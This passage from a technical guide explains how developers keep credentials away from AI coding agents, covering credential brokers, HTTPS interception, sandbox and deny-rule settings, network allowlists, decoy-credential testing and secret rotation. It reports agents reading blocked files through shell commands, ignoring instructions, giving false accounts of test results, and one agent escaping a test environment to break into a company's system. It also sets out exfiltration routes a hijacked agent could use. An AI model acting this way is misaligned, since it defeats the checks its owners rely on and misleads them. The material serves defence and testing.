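*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a similar broker worked as intended in all 16 probes. In one, a program without a credential sent GitHub a request that needs a login, and GitHub returned the account's identity. Other probes searched the program's surroundings, including 20 environment variables and 12 common credential paths, and found no secret. The search of the variables looked for suggestive names and known key formats, so it could have missed an ordinary password.

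### Getting past the encryption

In step 5 the broker has to change the request, which encryption normally prevents. Almost all online services use HTTPS, which uses a protocol called TLS to encrypt traffic between a program and a service. An ordinary proxy receives the name of the host the program is connecting to, then passes along data it cannot read or alter.

One solution is for the program to send its requests directly to the broker. Claude Code's `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting determines where it sends requests to the model. Anthropic explains that if this setting points to a broker on the same machine, the broker receives the requests unencrypted. It can then add the API key and encrypt each request before forwarding it. This is simple to set up, but it works only for programs that let the user change the address.

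Otherwise the broker has to decrypt the traffic. When a program connects to `api.github.com`, it checks the server's certificate, a signed statement that the server belongs to GitHub, and accepts it if the signature comes from an authority on its trusted list. The developer creates a private authority for the broker and adds it to that list inside the sandbox. The broker can then present its own certificate for `api.github.com`, decrypt the request, insert the token, and re-encrypt the request for the real GitHub. Codex gained this ability on 20 May 2026, according to *Codex CLI MITM Hooks* (2026).

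This covers most programs that make web requests, but not all. Programs usually learn of a proxy from the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`, but the `fetch()` function in Node.js, a common way to run JavaScript, ignores them by default. Other programs accept only one particular certificate and reject the broker's. Formal, a company that sells a proxy, says in *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* that Claude Code needs `HTTP_PROXY` for its own requests and a separate sandbox setting for requests from the commands it runs.

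A program that bypasses the broker sends the service a placeholder instead of the token and gets an error. The developer loses some time, but the mistake doesn't expose the token.

### Anthropic's git proxy

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a sandbox on a remote server. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a broker that lets the agent fetch and upload code without holding the user's GitHub token.

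Git in the sandbox logs in to the broker with a credential Anthropic made for this purpose. The broker checks that credential and the contents of the Git operation, including whether a push (an upload of commits) goes only to the session's configured branch. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. Commit-signing keys also stay outside the sandbox.

The check on contents matters because, in a Git push over HTTPS, the web address names the repository but the branch appears only in the body of the request. A broker that checks only addresses can't distinguish a push to a trial branch from one to `main`, the branch that usually holds the official version. GitHub's *Managing the push policy for your repository* explains that one push can by default update any number of branches, so the broker has to check every branch named in the body.

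An attacker who controlled the code in the sandbox couldn't take the GitHub token, but they could still read the repository and push harmful code to the permitted branch. Anthropic therefore overstates the protection when it claims that even in this case "the user is kept safe from further harm". Anthropic is also describing its own product, and the announcement cites no outside test of the proxy.

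### Docker, OpenShell and nono

Brokers that developers can run themselves differ in how closely they examine a request. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the developer's machine that serves agents in Docker's sandboxes. The real credential stays in the operating system's keychain, and the proxy inserts it when a request goes to a domain listed for that service. A DZone article reports that this boundary held in seven probes during real agent work, and that the network policy filters by hostname, which is much coarser than checking a Git branch.

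According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, replaces a placeholder with the real credential only in requests to the hosts, ports and paths listed for that credential. It also checks which program opened the connection, so a rule can allow `git` to reach GitHub but block a script. The limit on paths seems to be recent, since NVIDIA's *Providers v2* still listed it as planned in May 2026, so older versions may not enforce it.

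Another sandbox program, nono, runs its proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy listens at a local address with a separate path for each service, so programs can send it unencrypted requests. Later versions can also decrypt HTTPS traffic, but only for routes that need a credential or a detailed check.

| Design | Where the real secret lies | What the broker checks | Where it can add the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
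| Anthropic's git proxy | With a proxy service outside the sandbox | Session credential, repository and branch | Git operations |
| Docker | In the computer's keychain, or in a protected file on Linux machines without one | Domain | Web requests |
| OpenShell | In a record outside the sandbox | Program, host, port and path, plus the type of request if the user sets rules | Web requests, including two special kinds called GraphQL and WebSocket |
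| nono | With the proxy, outside the sandbox | Host, plus path and type of request if the user sets rules | Web requests |

These entries come from the makers' documentation. A developer who relies on one of these checks should test it with a request that the broker ought to refuse.

### Signing without releasing the key

The oldest widely used broker is the SSH agent, a small program unrelated to AI that holds a user's private SSH keys in memory. When the user logs in to a server, the login program requests a signature from the SSH agent, which returns one without releasing the key.

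Docker forwards a connection to the developer's SSH agent into its sandboxes, so an AI agent can use Git over SSH and sign commits but can't copy the private key. This protects the key better than a proxy protects a token, because even GitHub never receives the key.

An SSH agent controls very little of what happens after login. By default, it signs with any key it has loaded, and it can't detect which repository or branch the user changes. A hijacked AI agent could log in to any server that accepts one of those keys and is reachable under the sandbox's network rules. To reduce this risk, the developer can load only the key the task needs, using `ssh-add -c` so that the SSH agent asks for confirmation before each signature.

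*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a version for AI agents. Each service would have its own key, held in hardware, and a person would sign a statement of what the agent may do there. The person could also approve individual actions from another device. The proposal builds on existing systems such as OAuth and Git, but it is a starting point for a standard, so developers can't yet count on services accepting it.

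### Databases and other protocols

Replacing a placeholder works only if the secret would have appeared in the request. When a client logs in to PostgreSQL, a common database program, it normally computes an answer from the password and a random value. A client that has only a placeholder computes the wrong answer, and the traffic contains no placeholder for the broker to replace. Amazon's cloud storage has the same problem, because a program signs each request with its secret key and sends the signature but not the key.

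A broker for these services has to implement their protocols. A database broker can accept the agent's connection, log in to the database with the real password, and pass queries and results between the agent and the database. A storage broker can re-sign each request with the real key.

Anthropic also describes giving the agent a custom tool that runs outside the sandbox. The shop's developer could write one that looks up a single order. The agent would supply the order number, and the tool would log in and run a fixed query. This needs no certificate workarounds, and it prevents the agent from deleting a table or copying the customer list in one query. But someone has to write a tool for each kind of request.

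OpenShell can let database traffic through without inspecting it, but then its rules about individual requests don't apply. By default, it doesn't allow this for connections that use one of its stored credentials. The web shop's practice database doesn't need any of these measures.

### Whether using a credential means being able to read it

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) write in *CapSeal* that an agent with access to a key in a file or an environment variable "can both use and reveal the same bearer credential". Their prototype broker tries to let the agent use the credential without being able to reveal it. The broker gives the agent permission for a narrow action, and the agent can't export that permission.

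The objection fails when the broker sends the credential only to fixed destinations and never returns it to the agent. The agent can list pull requests on GitHub as often as it likes, but the responses don't contain the token. If the agent could choose the destination, it could send a request to a stranger's server, and the broker would include the token. Patterns that match many addresses are therefore risky. Docker's custom secrets, an experimental feature, accept patterns such as `**.example.com`, which matches every subdomain. This is reasonable for a company's own domain but dangerous for a hosting service where any customer can claim a subdomain.

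An agent can still learn a credential if the service repeats it. Docker replaces a custom secret's placeholder with the real value wherever the placeholder appears in a request to a permitted host. If a developer stored a GitHub token this way, the agent could post a comment containing the placeholder, and the broker would insert the real token. Anyone who could see the comment, including the agent, could then read the token.

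Replacing placeholders only in headers makes it harder for an agent to get the real key back in a response. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, as of May 2026, OpenShell replaced placeholders in web addresses but not in request bodies, and it did not alter responses, so a search service that repeated the query in its answer could have returned the real key. fnox inserts secrets only into headers, and if a response contains the real secret, it replaces it with the placeholder. This should catch an exact copy, though perhaps not one that the service has encoded differently.

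An agent can also create its own credential if the broker allows it. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* includes a sample policy that allows every type of request to GitHub's API under one repository's path. Those requests can add deploy keys, which are SSH keys for a single repository. If the token has administrator rights, the agent could generate a key pair, register the public key and keep the private key. The private key would work without the broker until the developer deleted the deploy key or the token used to create it.

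The same tutorial has the user paste the GitHub token into the conversation with Claude Code, which puts the token in the context window and makes the placeholder pointless. It is safer to follow the instructions NVIDIA links to for injecting the token instead.

### What a hijacked agent can still do

A broker that never reveals a credential still lets the agent act with it for as long as the session lasts. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a broker for agents in healthcare, acknowledges that an attacker who takes over an agent gains access to the proxy, though not to the keys. The damage depends on what the proxy permits. ZenML's proxy adds the token to every request for the allowed host, regardless of what the request does. The PocketOS agent could still have deleted the company's database through a broker like that.

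The broker therefore has to restrict actions as well as destinations. Varlock's *Proxy routing rules*, from a company that sells a competing broker, gives an example rule for blocking refunds at the payment company Stripe, which refuses requests to change anything under `/v1/refunds/`. On its own, this rule would still allow new charges, as well as refunds through an older address that Stripe keeps under each charge. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because the broker refuses anything the developer forgot to list.

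Rules based on web addresses don't work for GraphQL, a style of API in which all requests go to one address and the body names the action. Railway's API uses GraphQL, so a rule that distinguished adding a domain from deleting a volume would have had to check the request body. OpenShell can check it, but the rules for different interfaces have to be consistent. NVIDIA's sample policy forbids the agent to delete a branch through GitHub's GraphQL interface but permits the same deletion through the ordinary one.

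An agent can also leak data through a service it is permitted to use. Formal points out that an agent could hide a secret in an npm package or publish it as a gist, a short text hosted by GitHub. Docker's built-in GitHub service adds the token to requests for six domains, including `gist.github.com`. The broker in *Caging the Agents* limits the number and size of requests. These limits slow the copying of a large database but not of a password, which fits in one small request.

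The broker should log what it does so that the owner can later trace what a hijacked agent did. For each request, fnox records the type, domain, path and name of the secret used, but not the contents. A log like this shows that the agent pushed to a repository at a certain time, but not which branch it changed.

OpenShell's default mode, `audit`, logs requests that break the rules about permitted actions but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends this mode for trying out a policy. Once the rules work, the user has to set `enforce` to make OpenShell refuse such requests.

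### Protecting and running the broker

A broker holds several credentials in one place, so an attacker who breaks into it can take them all. The broker has to run where the agent can't read its files, memory or settings. fnox's documentation warns that its proxy is not a sandbox. An agent running as the same user can ignore the proxy and run `fnox get`, which prints the secret. fnox recommends putting an untrusted agent in a container or virtual machine that has no access to the stored credentials and no other route to the network.

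A broker that decrypts HTTPS traffic has another secret to protect, the private key of its certificate authority. Anyone who copies that key can impersonate any website to a program that trusts the authority. fnox creates a new authority for each session and keeps its key only in memory. The developer should add the authority to the trusted list only in the sandbox. The broker must also check the real service's certificate, because the agent's programs no longer can.

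Running a broker mostly takes the developer's time. Each new tool may need its own rules and certificate settings, and all authenticated work stops if the broker does. Some brokers also can't carry certain traffic. For example, fnox limits requests to 10 MiB and doesn't accept chunked uploads, which Git uses for larger pushes. The extra delay probably matters less, since a model often takes seconds per step and a broker on the same machine should add only a fraction of that.

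### A broker for the web shop's GitHub token

The web shop's agent needs only one authenticated action, uploading its work to a branch where the developer can review it. A proxy would have to read every push to check the branch, so it's easier to write a small broker that performs the upload itself.

The developer keeps the 30-day token for the shop's repository in their own account on the laptop. They give the token permission to read and write the repository's contents, but not to change settings, add deploy keys or edit automated workflows.

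The agent works in its own account, on a branch called `agent/checkout`. When a change is ready, it saves the new commits as a bundle, a single file that Git can read like a repository, in a shared folder:

```
git bundle create /srv/handoff/fix.bundle main..agent/checkout
```

A timer in the developer's account runs the following script every minute in the developer's own copy of the project:

```
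set -e
cp /srv/handoff/fix.bundle /home/maria/fix.bundle
git fetch /home/maria/fix.bundle agent/checkout
git push https://github.com/maria/shop.git FETCH_HEAD:refs/heads/agent/checkout
```

The first line makes the script stop if any command fails. The script then copies the bundle, reads the commits without running the agent's code, and uploads them with the developer's token. Without the copy, the agent could put a folder where the bundle should be, and Git might open it as a repository with settings the agent wrote. The agent's account must not be able to change the script or the developer's copy of the project.

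| What a hijacked agent might try | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the GitHub token | Fails while the agent's account can't read the developer's files |
| Change `main` or another repository | Fails, because the script names one branch of one repository |
| Delete the branch or overwrite its history | Fails, because the script only adds commits |
| Create a deploy key | Fails, because the script can't do it and the token doesn't permit it |
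| Upload harmful code to `agent/checkout` | Succeeds |
| Put the payment test key or another readable file in a commit | Succeeds, and everyone who can read the repository can see it |

A hijacked agent might also make a bundle that exploits a flaw in Git, which reads the file with the developer's permissions. The developer should therefore keep Git up to date.

The developer can now read the agent's changes on GitHub instead of handling patches on the laptop. Harmful code reaches the live shop only if they merge it into `main`, so they still have to read each change. But the code may run before then, because many projects have a GitHub Actions workflow that tests every new branch, and some deployment platforms build a preview of each one. Both run the code with whatever secrets the developer has given them. Before starting the timer, the developer should turn these features off for `agent/checkout`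 or make sure they receive only test values.

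## Blocking the reads that remain and testing the block

The agent can no longer reach the web shop's live secrets, but its account still holds the practice database password, the payment test key, and the login the harness uses to contact the model. More secrets may end up there later, for instance if the developer logs in to a cloud tool from the wrong terminal and the tool saves a token in `~/.aws`. Developers who run the agent in their own account have far more to protect, including SSH keys and saved logins.

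Four kinds of protection can block these reads. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Layer | What enforces it | Which processes it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Nothing beyond the model's own compliance | None |
| Deny rules | The harness, before it runs a tool call | The harness's file tools and the shell commands it recognises |
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel (the core of the operating system), while a command runs | Shell commands and every program they start |
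| Container or virtual machine without the secrets | The kernel or the virtual machine software | Everything inside, including the harness |

### Written instructions

A developer can write "never open `.env`" in a prompt or in `CLAUDE.md`, the file of standing instructions for Claude Code. Anthropic explains that these instructions affect what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

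In 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. One agent wrote that it focuses on solving the problem and skips checking the rules. In 28 reports, the harness had dropped the instruction while shortening a long conversation. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it couldn't follow one that the harness had removed from its context window.

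Instructions can still prevent accidental reads, especially if they remove the agent's reason to read the file. The web shop's developer could list the setting names without their values in a file called `.env.example` and tell the agent to look there.

### Deny rules on the file tools

A deny rule makes the harness refuse a tool call. In Claude Code, the deny rule `Read(~/.ssh/**)` blocks reads of everything in the SSH folder. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow rules, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule.

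How a path begins determines how far a rule reaches. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, `Read(.env)` covers the current folder and everything below it, but not a parent folder or another project. `Read(//**/.env)` covers the whole disk. A single slash at the start means the project folder, so `Read(/home/maria/**)` doesn't protect Maria's home directory; the rule needs two slashes, as in `Read(//home/maria/**)`. Claude Code also blocks reads through links to a protected file.

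These rules cover the built-in file tools and some shell commands that Claude Code recognises, such as `cat` and `head`. They don't cover a Python or Node.js script that opens the file itself, so they can't block reads by scripts that `npm test` runs. A deny rule can also name a shell command, but Claude Code matches the rule against the command's text. Anthropic warns that such a rule isn't a security boundary around the program, because a differently written command can run the same program.

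Permission prompts don't fill these gaps. Claude Code treats `cat`, `grep` and similar commands as read-only and normally runs them without prompting the user. In Manual mode, it prompts the user before its file tools access files outside the folder where it started, but Anthropic describes this boundary as a permission prompt, and the user can approve the read.

### Operating-system sandboxes

The operating system enforces a sandbox on a running process, so the sandbox can stop a script that the harness never examined. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. On Windows, it runs only inside the Linux subsystem WSL2. The sandbox is off by default, and users turn it on with `/sandbox`.

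Turning on the sandbox does not protect stored secrets unless the user also lists what to hide. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder and a few other places, but it can read almost the whole computer, including credential files.

Claude Code now has a setting for this, `sandbox.credentials`, which takes a list of files and environment variables. Each entry has one of two modes.

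- `deny` blocks reads of the file, or removes the variable before each sandboxed command.
- `mask` works like a credential broker and gives the command only a placeholder. On macOS, this mode blocks a file completely instead.

Anthropic supplies no ready-made list, so anything the user forgets to include stays readable. Masking also has an unsafe default. A user can give a pattern that marks the secret part of a file, but if the pattern matches nothing, commands on Linux can read the real file. Setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` prevents this.

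The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Neither a `sandbox.credentials` entry nor the older `denyRead` setting stops Claude Code's own Read tool, which runs inside the harness. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* (2026) says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. Microsoft used a similar gap to read an API key through Claude Code's file tool after the harness had removed the key from shell commands.

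Claude Code does apply `Read` deny rules to the sandbox, so one rule can cover both the Read tool and sandboxed commands. It is therefore simplest to write the `Read` rules first and then turn the sandbox on. The agent's account in the web shop could have these settings in `~/.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(~/.aws/**)",
      "Read(~/.ssh/**)",
      "Read(~/.claude/.credentials.json)"
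    ]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The third rule protects Claude Code's own login, which it keeps in that file on Linux. The harness opens the file directly rather than through the Read tool, so the rule shouldn't log Claude Code out. The developer leaves `.env` off the list because the shop needs that file to start, and the two secrets still in it are harmless.

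The last two settings block two ways for commands to run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless `failIfUnavailable` is on. And if a command fails in the sandbox, the model may try to rerun it outside. Claude Code usually asks for approval first, but an existing allow rule for the command counts as approval. `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` turns these retries off.

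Hooks and local MCP servers run outside both the deny rules and the sandbox, with the user's full access. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as before each tool call. A permission rule can stop the agent from calling an MCP server's tools, but it doesn't limit which files the server opens. The sandbox does prevent commands from changing the project's `.mcp.json` and Claude Code's settings, because a command that could edit them could add a hook and escape the sandbox.

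The web shop also shows why people make exceptions to a sandbox. On Linux, a sandboxed command can't connect to a database running elsewhere on the same laptop, so the checkout tests would fail. The developer could list `npm test` under `excludedCommands`, which makes it run outside the sandbox. But the agent can edit the project's test files, so it could then run any code it writes outside the sandbox too. The separate user account would still keep the live secrets out of reach, but the harness's login would be exposed.

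### Containers and virtual machines

A developer can keep secrets stored elsewhere on the computer out of an agent's reach by running the harness in a container or virtual machine and mounting only the project folder. The Read tool, test scripts and hooks then have no SSH key to find. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process this way for anyone who wants a single boundary around everything. A virtual machine has its own kernel instead of sharing the computer's, as a container does, so code inside it has less chance to exploit a flaw in the main system.

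For programs built on its models, OpenAI similarly recommends virtual machines, and separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data.

The protection depends on what the developer puts inside the container. Mounting the whole home directory exposes every secret in it to the agent. Anthropic warns that passing through Docker's control socket, which lets programs manage containers, effectively gives access to the whole computer. The harness's login usually has to be in the container too, unless a broker supplies it.

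The web shop's second user account protects files much as a container does. The kernel blocks access to the developer's home directory whether the request comes from the Read tool, a hook or an MCP server. But a user account doesn't restrict the network, while a container can add a firewall. If the practice database runs in the same container, the tests need no exception. A container is probably less work in the long run for a project that needs many exceptions to the sandbox.

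### Defaults in four harnesses

Default protection varies between products. The table is based on a comparison Zhong and colleagues made in spring 2026.

| Harness | File tools reading outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands | Users' own rules for file tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Off | By path and by tool |
| Codex | Asks | On, but offers to rerun failed commands outside | None |
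| Cursor | Allows | On, but offers to rerun failed commands outside | A blocklist that it applies as best it can |
| Gemini CLI | Refuses | Off | By tool |

By default, none of the four agents asked for permission before its file tools read files inside the project, where a `.env` file normally sits. The entries for Cursor and Gemini CLI may be out of date.

OpenAI has since added permission profiles to Codex, though the profiles were still in beta when it published *Permissions*. A profile can include the line `"**/*.env" = "deny"`, which stops sandboxed commands from reading files such as `.env`, but not `.env.production`. On Linux and Windows, Codex may need to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, down to a depth the user sets. Files that are deeper or added later might therefore stay readable. Another OpenAI page uses `none` instead of `deny`, so users should check which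 value their version accepts.

Codex's standard `:workspace` profile appears to restrict writing more than reading, as Claude Code's sandbox does. OpenAI's example of a stricter profile starts from `:workspace` and adds a rule against reading the rest of the disk, which would be unnecessary if `:workspace` already had one. Profiles also don't control MCP servers or commands that the user has approved to run outside the sandbox.

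### Why these protections fail in practice

Zhong and colleagues looked for the causes of misuse in all 290 reports, and a single report can have several. Four of the causes concern the protections described here.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| Shell commands fell outside the rules for file tools | 77 |
| A filter judged a command by its text, not its effect | 52 |
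| The sandbox didn't suit the work | 41 |

In the 77 reports about shell commands, the harness applied a rule to its file tools but not to its shell. When the file tool refused to open a file, some agents opened it with a shell command instead. An agent can do this without bad intent, since it will naturally try another way to open a file it needs for its task.

Command filters are meant to close this gap, but an agent can get the same effect with a different command, and a command's effects can depend on the files it runs. A filter that allows `npm test` because it is usually safe can't determine what the current test files do.

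Sandboxes were too strict in some ways and too loose in others. They blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. The harness then offered to rerun the blocked command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users turned the sandbox off. Even with the sandbox on, agents could still delete project files or leak credentials it let them read.

These counts cover every kind of file misuse, including deletion, so they don't show which cause leads to the most leaked secrets. They also can't show how often each protection works, because people rarely report an attack that a deny rule stopped.

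Automatic approval is the most common of the four causes, and it usually begins with too many prompts. A session can produce hundreds, and people tire of reading them and either approve everything or turn on a mode that does it for them. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. Reading more carefully helps only if the prompt is informative, and in 31 reports it wasn't. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run.

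A UT Austin lecture on agent permissions distinguishes the boundary, which limits what an agent can access, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. It treats prompt fatigue as a problem with the approval policy. So a developer can use the boundary to block everything the task will never need, and reserve prompts for the few cases where they might approve the request.

Claude Code's auto-allow mode runs sandboxed commands without asking the user. This is worthwhile once the user has listed the credentials to hide. With the default settings, though, a script can read `~/.aws` without the prompt that might have led the user to stop it.

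### Asking at the moment of the read

YoloFS, an experimental Linux file system by Zhong and colleagues, sits between the agent's commands and the real disk. Its permission prompts cover access to files rather than commands. It holds back writes, but that doesn't stop an agent from reading secrets, so it also checks sensitive reads before they happen.

The user gives each path one of five policies.

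| Policy | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `write-ask` | Allowed | Asks |
| `read-only` | Allowed | Blocked |
| `ask` | Asks | Asks |
| `deny` | Blocked | Blocked |

A path without its own policy inherits the policy of the nearest folder above it that has one. The user could set the home directory to `ask`, the project to `allow` and `~/.ssh` to `deny`. These policies never give a program more access than the user already has.

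Here is what happens if the agent builds a project that contains a malicious package and the package's script tries to read a file under `ask`.

1. YoloFS pauses the part of the program that requested the file.
2. It shows the user the path, the type of access and the program's name.
3. The user allows or denies the access, once or for the future.
4. YoloFS applies the decision and lets the program continue. If the user doesn't answer in time, it denies the access.

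Pausing to ask the user is the main advance over an ordinary sandbox, which can only apply rules that the user wrote beforehand. The question is also easier to answer, because "May this build read your SSH key?" is much more informative than the text of a build command. The agent can't answer for the user or change the rules.

Permanent permission is risky for secrets, however, because YoloFS applies a decision to the path regardless of which program opens it. If the user permanently allows `git` to read an SSH key, a malicious script can later read the same key without triggering a prompt.

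The best-known result from the YoloFS tests concerns file damage rather than secrets. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged files, such as a code checker that deleted source files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3 it accepted the changes, but YoloFS had held them back, so the user could still reject them. But if a user approves a request to read a key, YoloFS can record the read but can't reverse it.

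In 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone and 0.4 for Codex. This suggests that asking about paths can reduce approval fatigue. But a program approved every prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether tired people would refuse the right requests. The researchers also told the agents to use shell commands, so the results don't show how well YoloFS controls a harness's built-in file tools.

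### Network allowlists

A network allowlist, which lists the sites a process may contact, is a second barrier when a read is not blocked. If a README contains instructions to send `.env` to a stranger's web address and the agent tries to follow them with a shell command, the allowlist blocks the request.

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can't connect to the network directly. They go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the name of each site against a list of allowed sites. The list starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the user when a command needs a site that isn't on it. With `strictAllowlist`, it blocks the site without asking. Codex keeps the network off in its default sandbox mode, according to OpenAI, and the user can turn it on with rules for individual sites.

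Like the file rules, these lists apply only to commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules, and hooks and local MCP servers can connect without restriction. The lists also don't affect the harness's connection to the model provider, which carries the contents of any file the Read tool opens.

An allowed site can still receive a secret because the proxy checks where a request goes, not what it contains. GitHub, for example, stores uploads from any user, including an attacker. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can make data theft possible, and OpenAI says its rules don't determine whether an allowed site is trustworthy. Anthropic's proxy also doesn't decrypt traffic by default and relies on the site name that the program supplies, so hostile code may be able to reach sites that aren't on the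 list.

The list should therefore be short. The web shop's tests need the payment company's test address. Installing packages also requires the npm registry, but the developer can install them before the session and then leave the registry off the list.

An allowlist doesn't make the file rules unnecessary. Without them, Anthropic notes, a hijacked agent could tamper with the system to regain network access.

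### Testing with decoy credentials

A rule that is missing a slash looks much like one that works. The developer can find such mistakes by creating decoy credentials, which are fake secrets that grant no access, and checking which processes can read them.

1. Put a decoy at each protected path. Each one contains a different random marker, such as `DECOY-aws-4b91`. It goes in a new file beside any real credentials, never in place of them.
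2. Put another decoy in the project folder, where the agent is supposed to be able to read it. If the agent can't, the test itself is faulty.
3. List every kind of process the agent can start, such as file tools, shell commands, scripts, hooks and MCP servers. Include any command excluded from the sandbox.
4. Write down the expected result for each process and each decoy.
5. Ask the agent to open each decoy by each route. The request gives the path but not the marker, and explains that the file is a test.
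6. Record what happened, with the date and the harness version.

The explanation in step 5 matters because a model may refuse to open what looks like a password file. A refusal doesn't test the deny rule or the sandbox, so the developer should record it as "not tested". If the block works, the harness or the operating system returns an error.

During the test, the developer should approve ordinary permission prompts, because a tired user might do the same. If Claude Code offers to run a command outside the sandbox, the developer should decline and note the offer, because the settings above should prevent such offers. Commands that the developer types at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so they don't test the sandbox.

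The agent's account of the result isn't reliable evidence. Zhong and colleagues found that agents gave false accounts in 11% of the reports where their reaction was known. The developer should instead search the session's transcript for the marker. To test whether hooks can read the decoy, the developer can add a temporary hook that tries to open it and records only "readable" or "blocked". An MCP server with a file-reading tool can try to open the decoy directly.

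Suppose the web shop's developer had protected `~/.aws` with a `sandbox.credentials` entry, forgotten the `Read` rule, and excluded `npm test` from the sandbox. The record might look like this, with one decoy in the agent's account and one in the developer's. The results are predictions based on Anthropic's description of Claude Code, and a real test could differ.

| Process | `~/.aws/decoy`: expected | `~/.aws/decoy`: actual | `/home/maria/decoy`: expected | `/home/maria/decoy`: actual |
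|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read tool | Blocked | **Readable** | Blocked | Blocked |
| `cat` in the shell | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Node.js script in the shell | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| `npm test`, outside the sandbox | Readable | Readable | Blocked | Blocked |
| Hook | Readable | Readable | Blocked | Blocked |
| Local MCP server | Readable | Readable | Blocked | Blocked |

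The Read tool opened a file that the developer thought was safe. Adding `Read(~/.aws/**)` should fix this, and the developer reruns that row's test to confirm it. The other entries marked readable aren't faults in the settings, but they mean no real credential should be in the agent's `~/.aws` while those processes can run. The separate account blocked every process from the developer's home directory.

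The developer tests the network block separately by asking the agent to request a harmless page from a site that isn't on the list of allowed sites, once with a shell command and once with the tool for fetching web pages. The request doesn't need to contain a decoy, because the proxy filters requests by site name. A request to an allowed site should succeed, which confirms that the connection works.

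A clean record shows only that these attempts failed on this version. Updates can change the result even if the developer's settings stay the same. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, for example, a project's settings could re-enable retries outside the sandbox after the user had disabled them in their own settings. Upgrading to Ubuntu 24.04 or later can also stop bubblewrap from working until the user adds a security profile. The developer should repeat the test after updating the harness or the operating system, and after adding a hook, an MCP server or an exception to the sandbox.

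## What to do after a secret has been exposed

A setup that passed its last test can still leak secrets. A developer may find a real password in a session transcript or get a warning from GitHub about a key in a commit. They then have to decide whether to replace the secret and how fast.

### Which exposures call for rotation

The answer depends first on who could have read the secret.

| Who could read it | For how long | What to do |
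|---|---|---|
| Only the model provider | The provider's retention period | Rotate the same day if the secret opens live systems, money or customer data. Otherwise make a note of it |
| Everyone with access to a shared log or transcript | Until someone deletes the log and its backups | Rotate the same day, unless the secret opens only practice data |
| The public, or whoever controls an unknown address | Indefinitely | Revoke at once, even if the live service stops working |

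How long the provider keeps the data depends on the account. Under Anthropic's standard terms for Claude Code, the period ranges from 30 days to five years. These terms change, so the developer should check the current ones for the account the agent used. If a colleague or a backup service receives the folder where the harness keeps its transcripts, they can read the transcripts too.

Deciding whether to replace a secret is harder when only the provider has seen it. On a strict view, any value that has entered a context window is compromised and the owner should replace it, because the owner can't inspect the provider's records or easily trace every copy the agent made during the session. A fixed rule also means people don't have to judge their own mistakes, which they may do too leniently.

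WorkOS, which sells login services, was similarly strict after a security researcher's agent escaped from a test environment and broke into one of its internal applications. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), the researcher confirmed deleting the customer data without sharing it further, but WorkOS still replaced the credentials for connected services. However, a break-in is a stronger reason to replace credentials than an agent's routine read of a secret.

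Under a graded approach, the owner decides whether to replace a secret by considering who received it, how long they will keep it, what it gives access to and how hard it would be to replace. In Roleke's experiment, every agent sent at least one secret to its provider on every run, so an owner who followed the strict rule of replacing every exposed secret might have to replace something after nearly every session. If the new value went into the same file, the next session would expose it again. Constant rotation also causes outages, and people may stop following the rule.

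The graded view amounts to a rough comparison. Replacing the secret is worthwhile if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that someone misuses the exposed copy, L is the loss this would cause, and c is the cost of replacing the secret. Suppose that replacing the web shop's live payment key takes work worth $30, and that misuse would cost $20,000. Replacement then pays if p is above 0.15%. For the practice database password, L is close to zero, so hardly any value of p would justify the trouble.

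The best argument for the strict view is that nobody outside the provider can measure p. But even a tiny p is enough to justify replacing a powerful key, so the two views disagree mainly about weak secrets. The graded view works better for an owner who has recorded what each secret opens. Without that record, the owner can't estimate L and is safer with the strict view.

The inventory also helps decide which credentials to replace first. Help Net Security reports that 24% of the hardcoded credentials Hush Security found in tool-server configurations were of types that have broad access and never expire by design. Those should be replaced before a token that has narrow access and expires within hours.

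### How quickly attackers use a leaked key

In November 2026, Microsoft disclosed a case in which an attacker's AI agent went from searching GitHub to stealing a company's data in five minutes. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX, the framework from GitGuardian's repository test, to search for application secrets, which are credentials that programs use to log in to other services.

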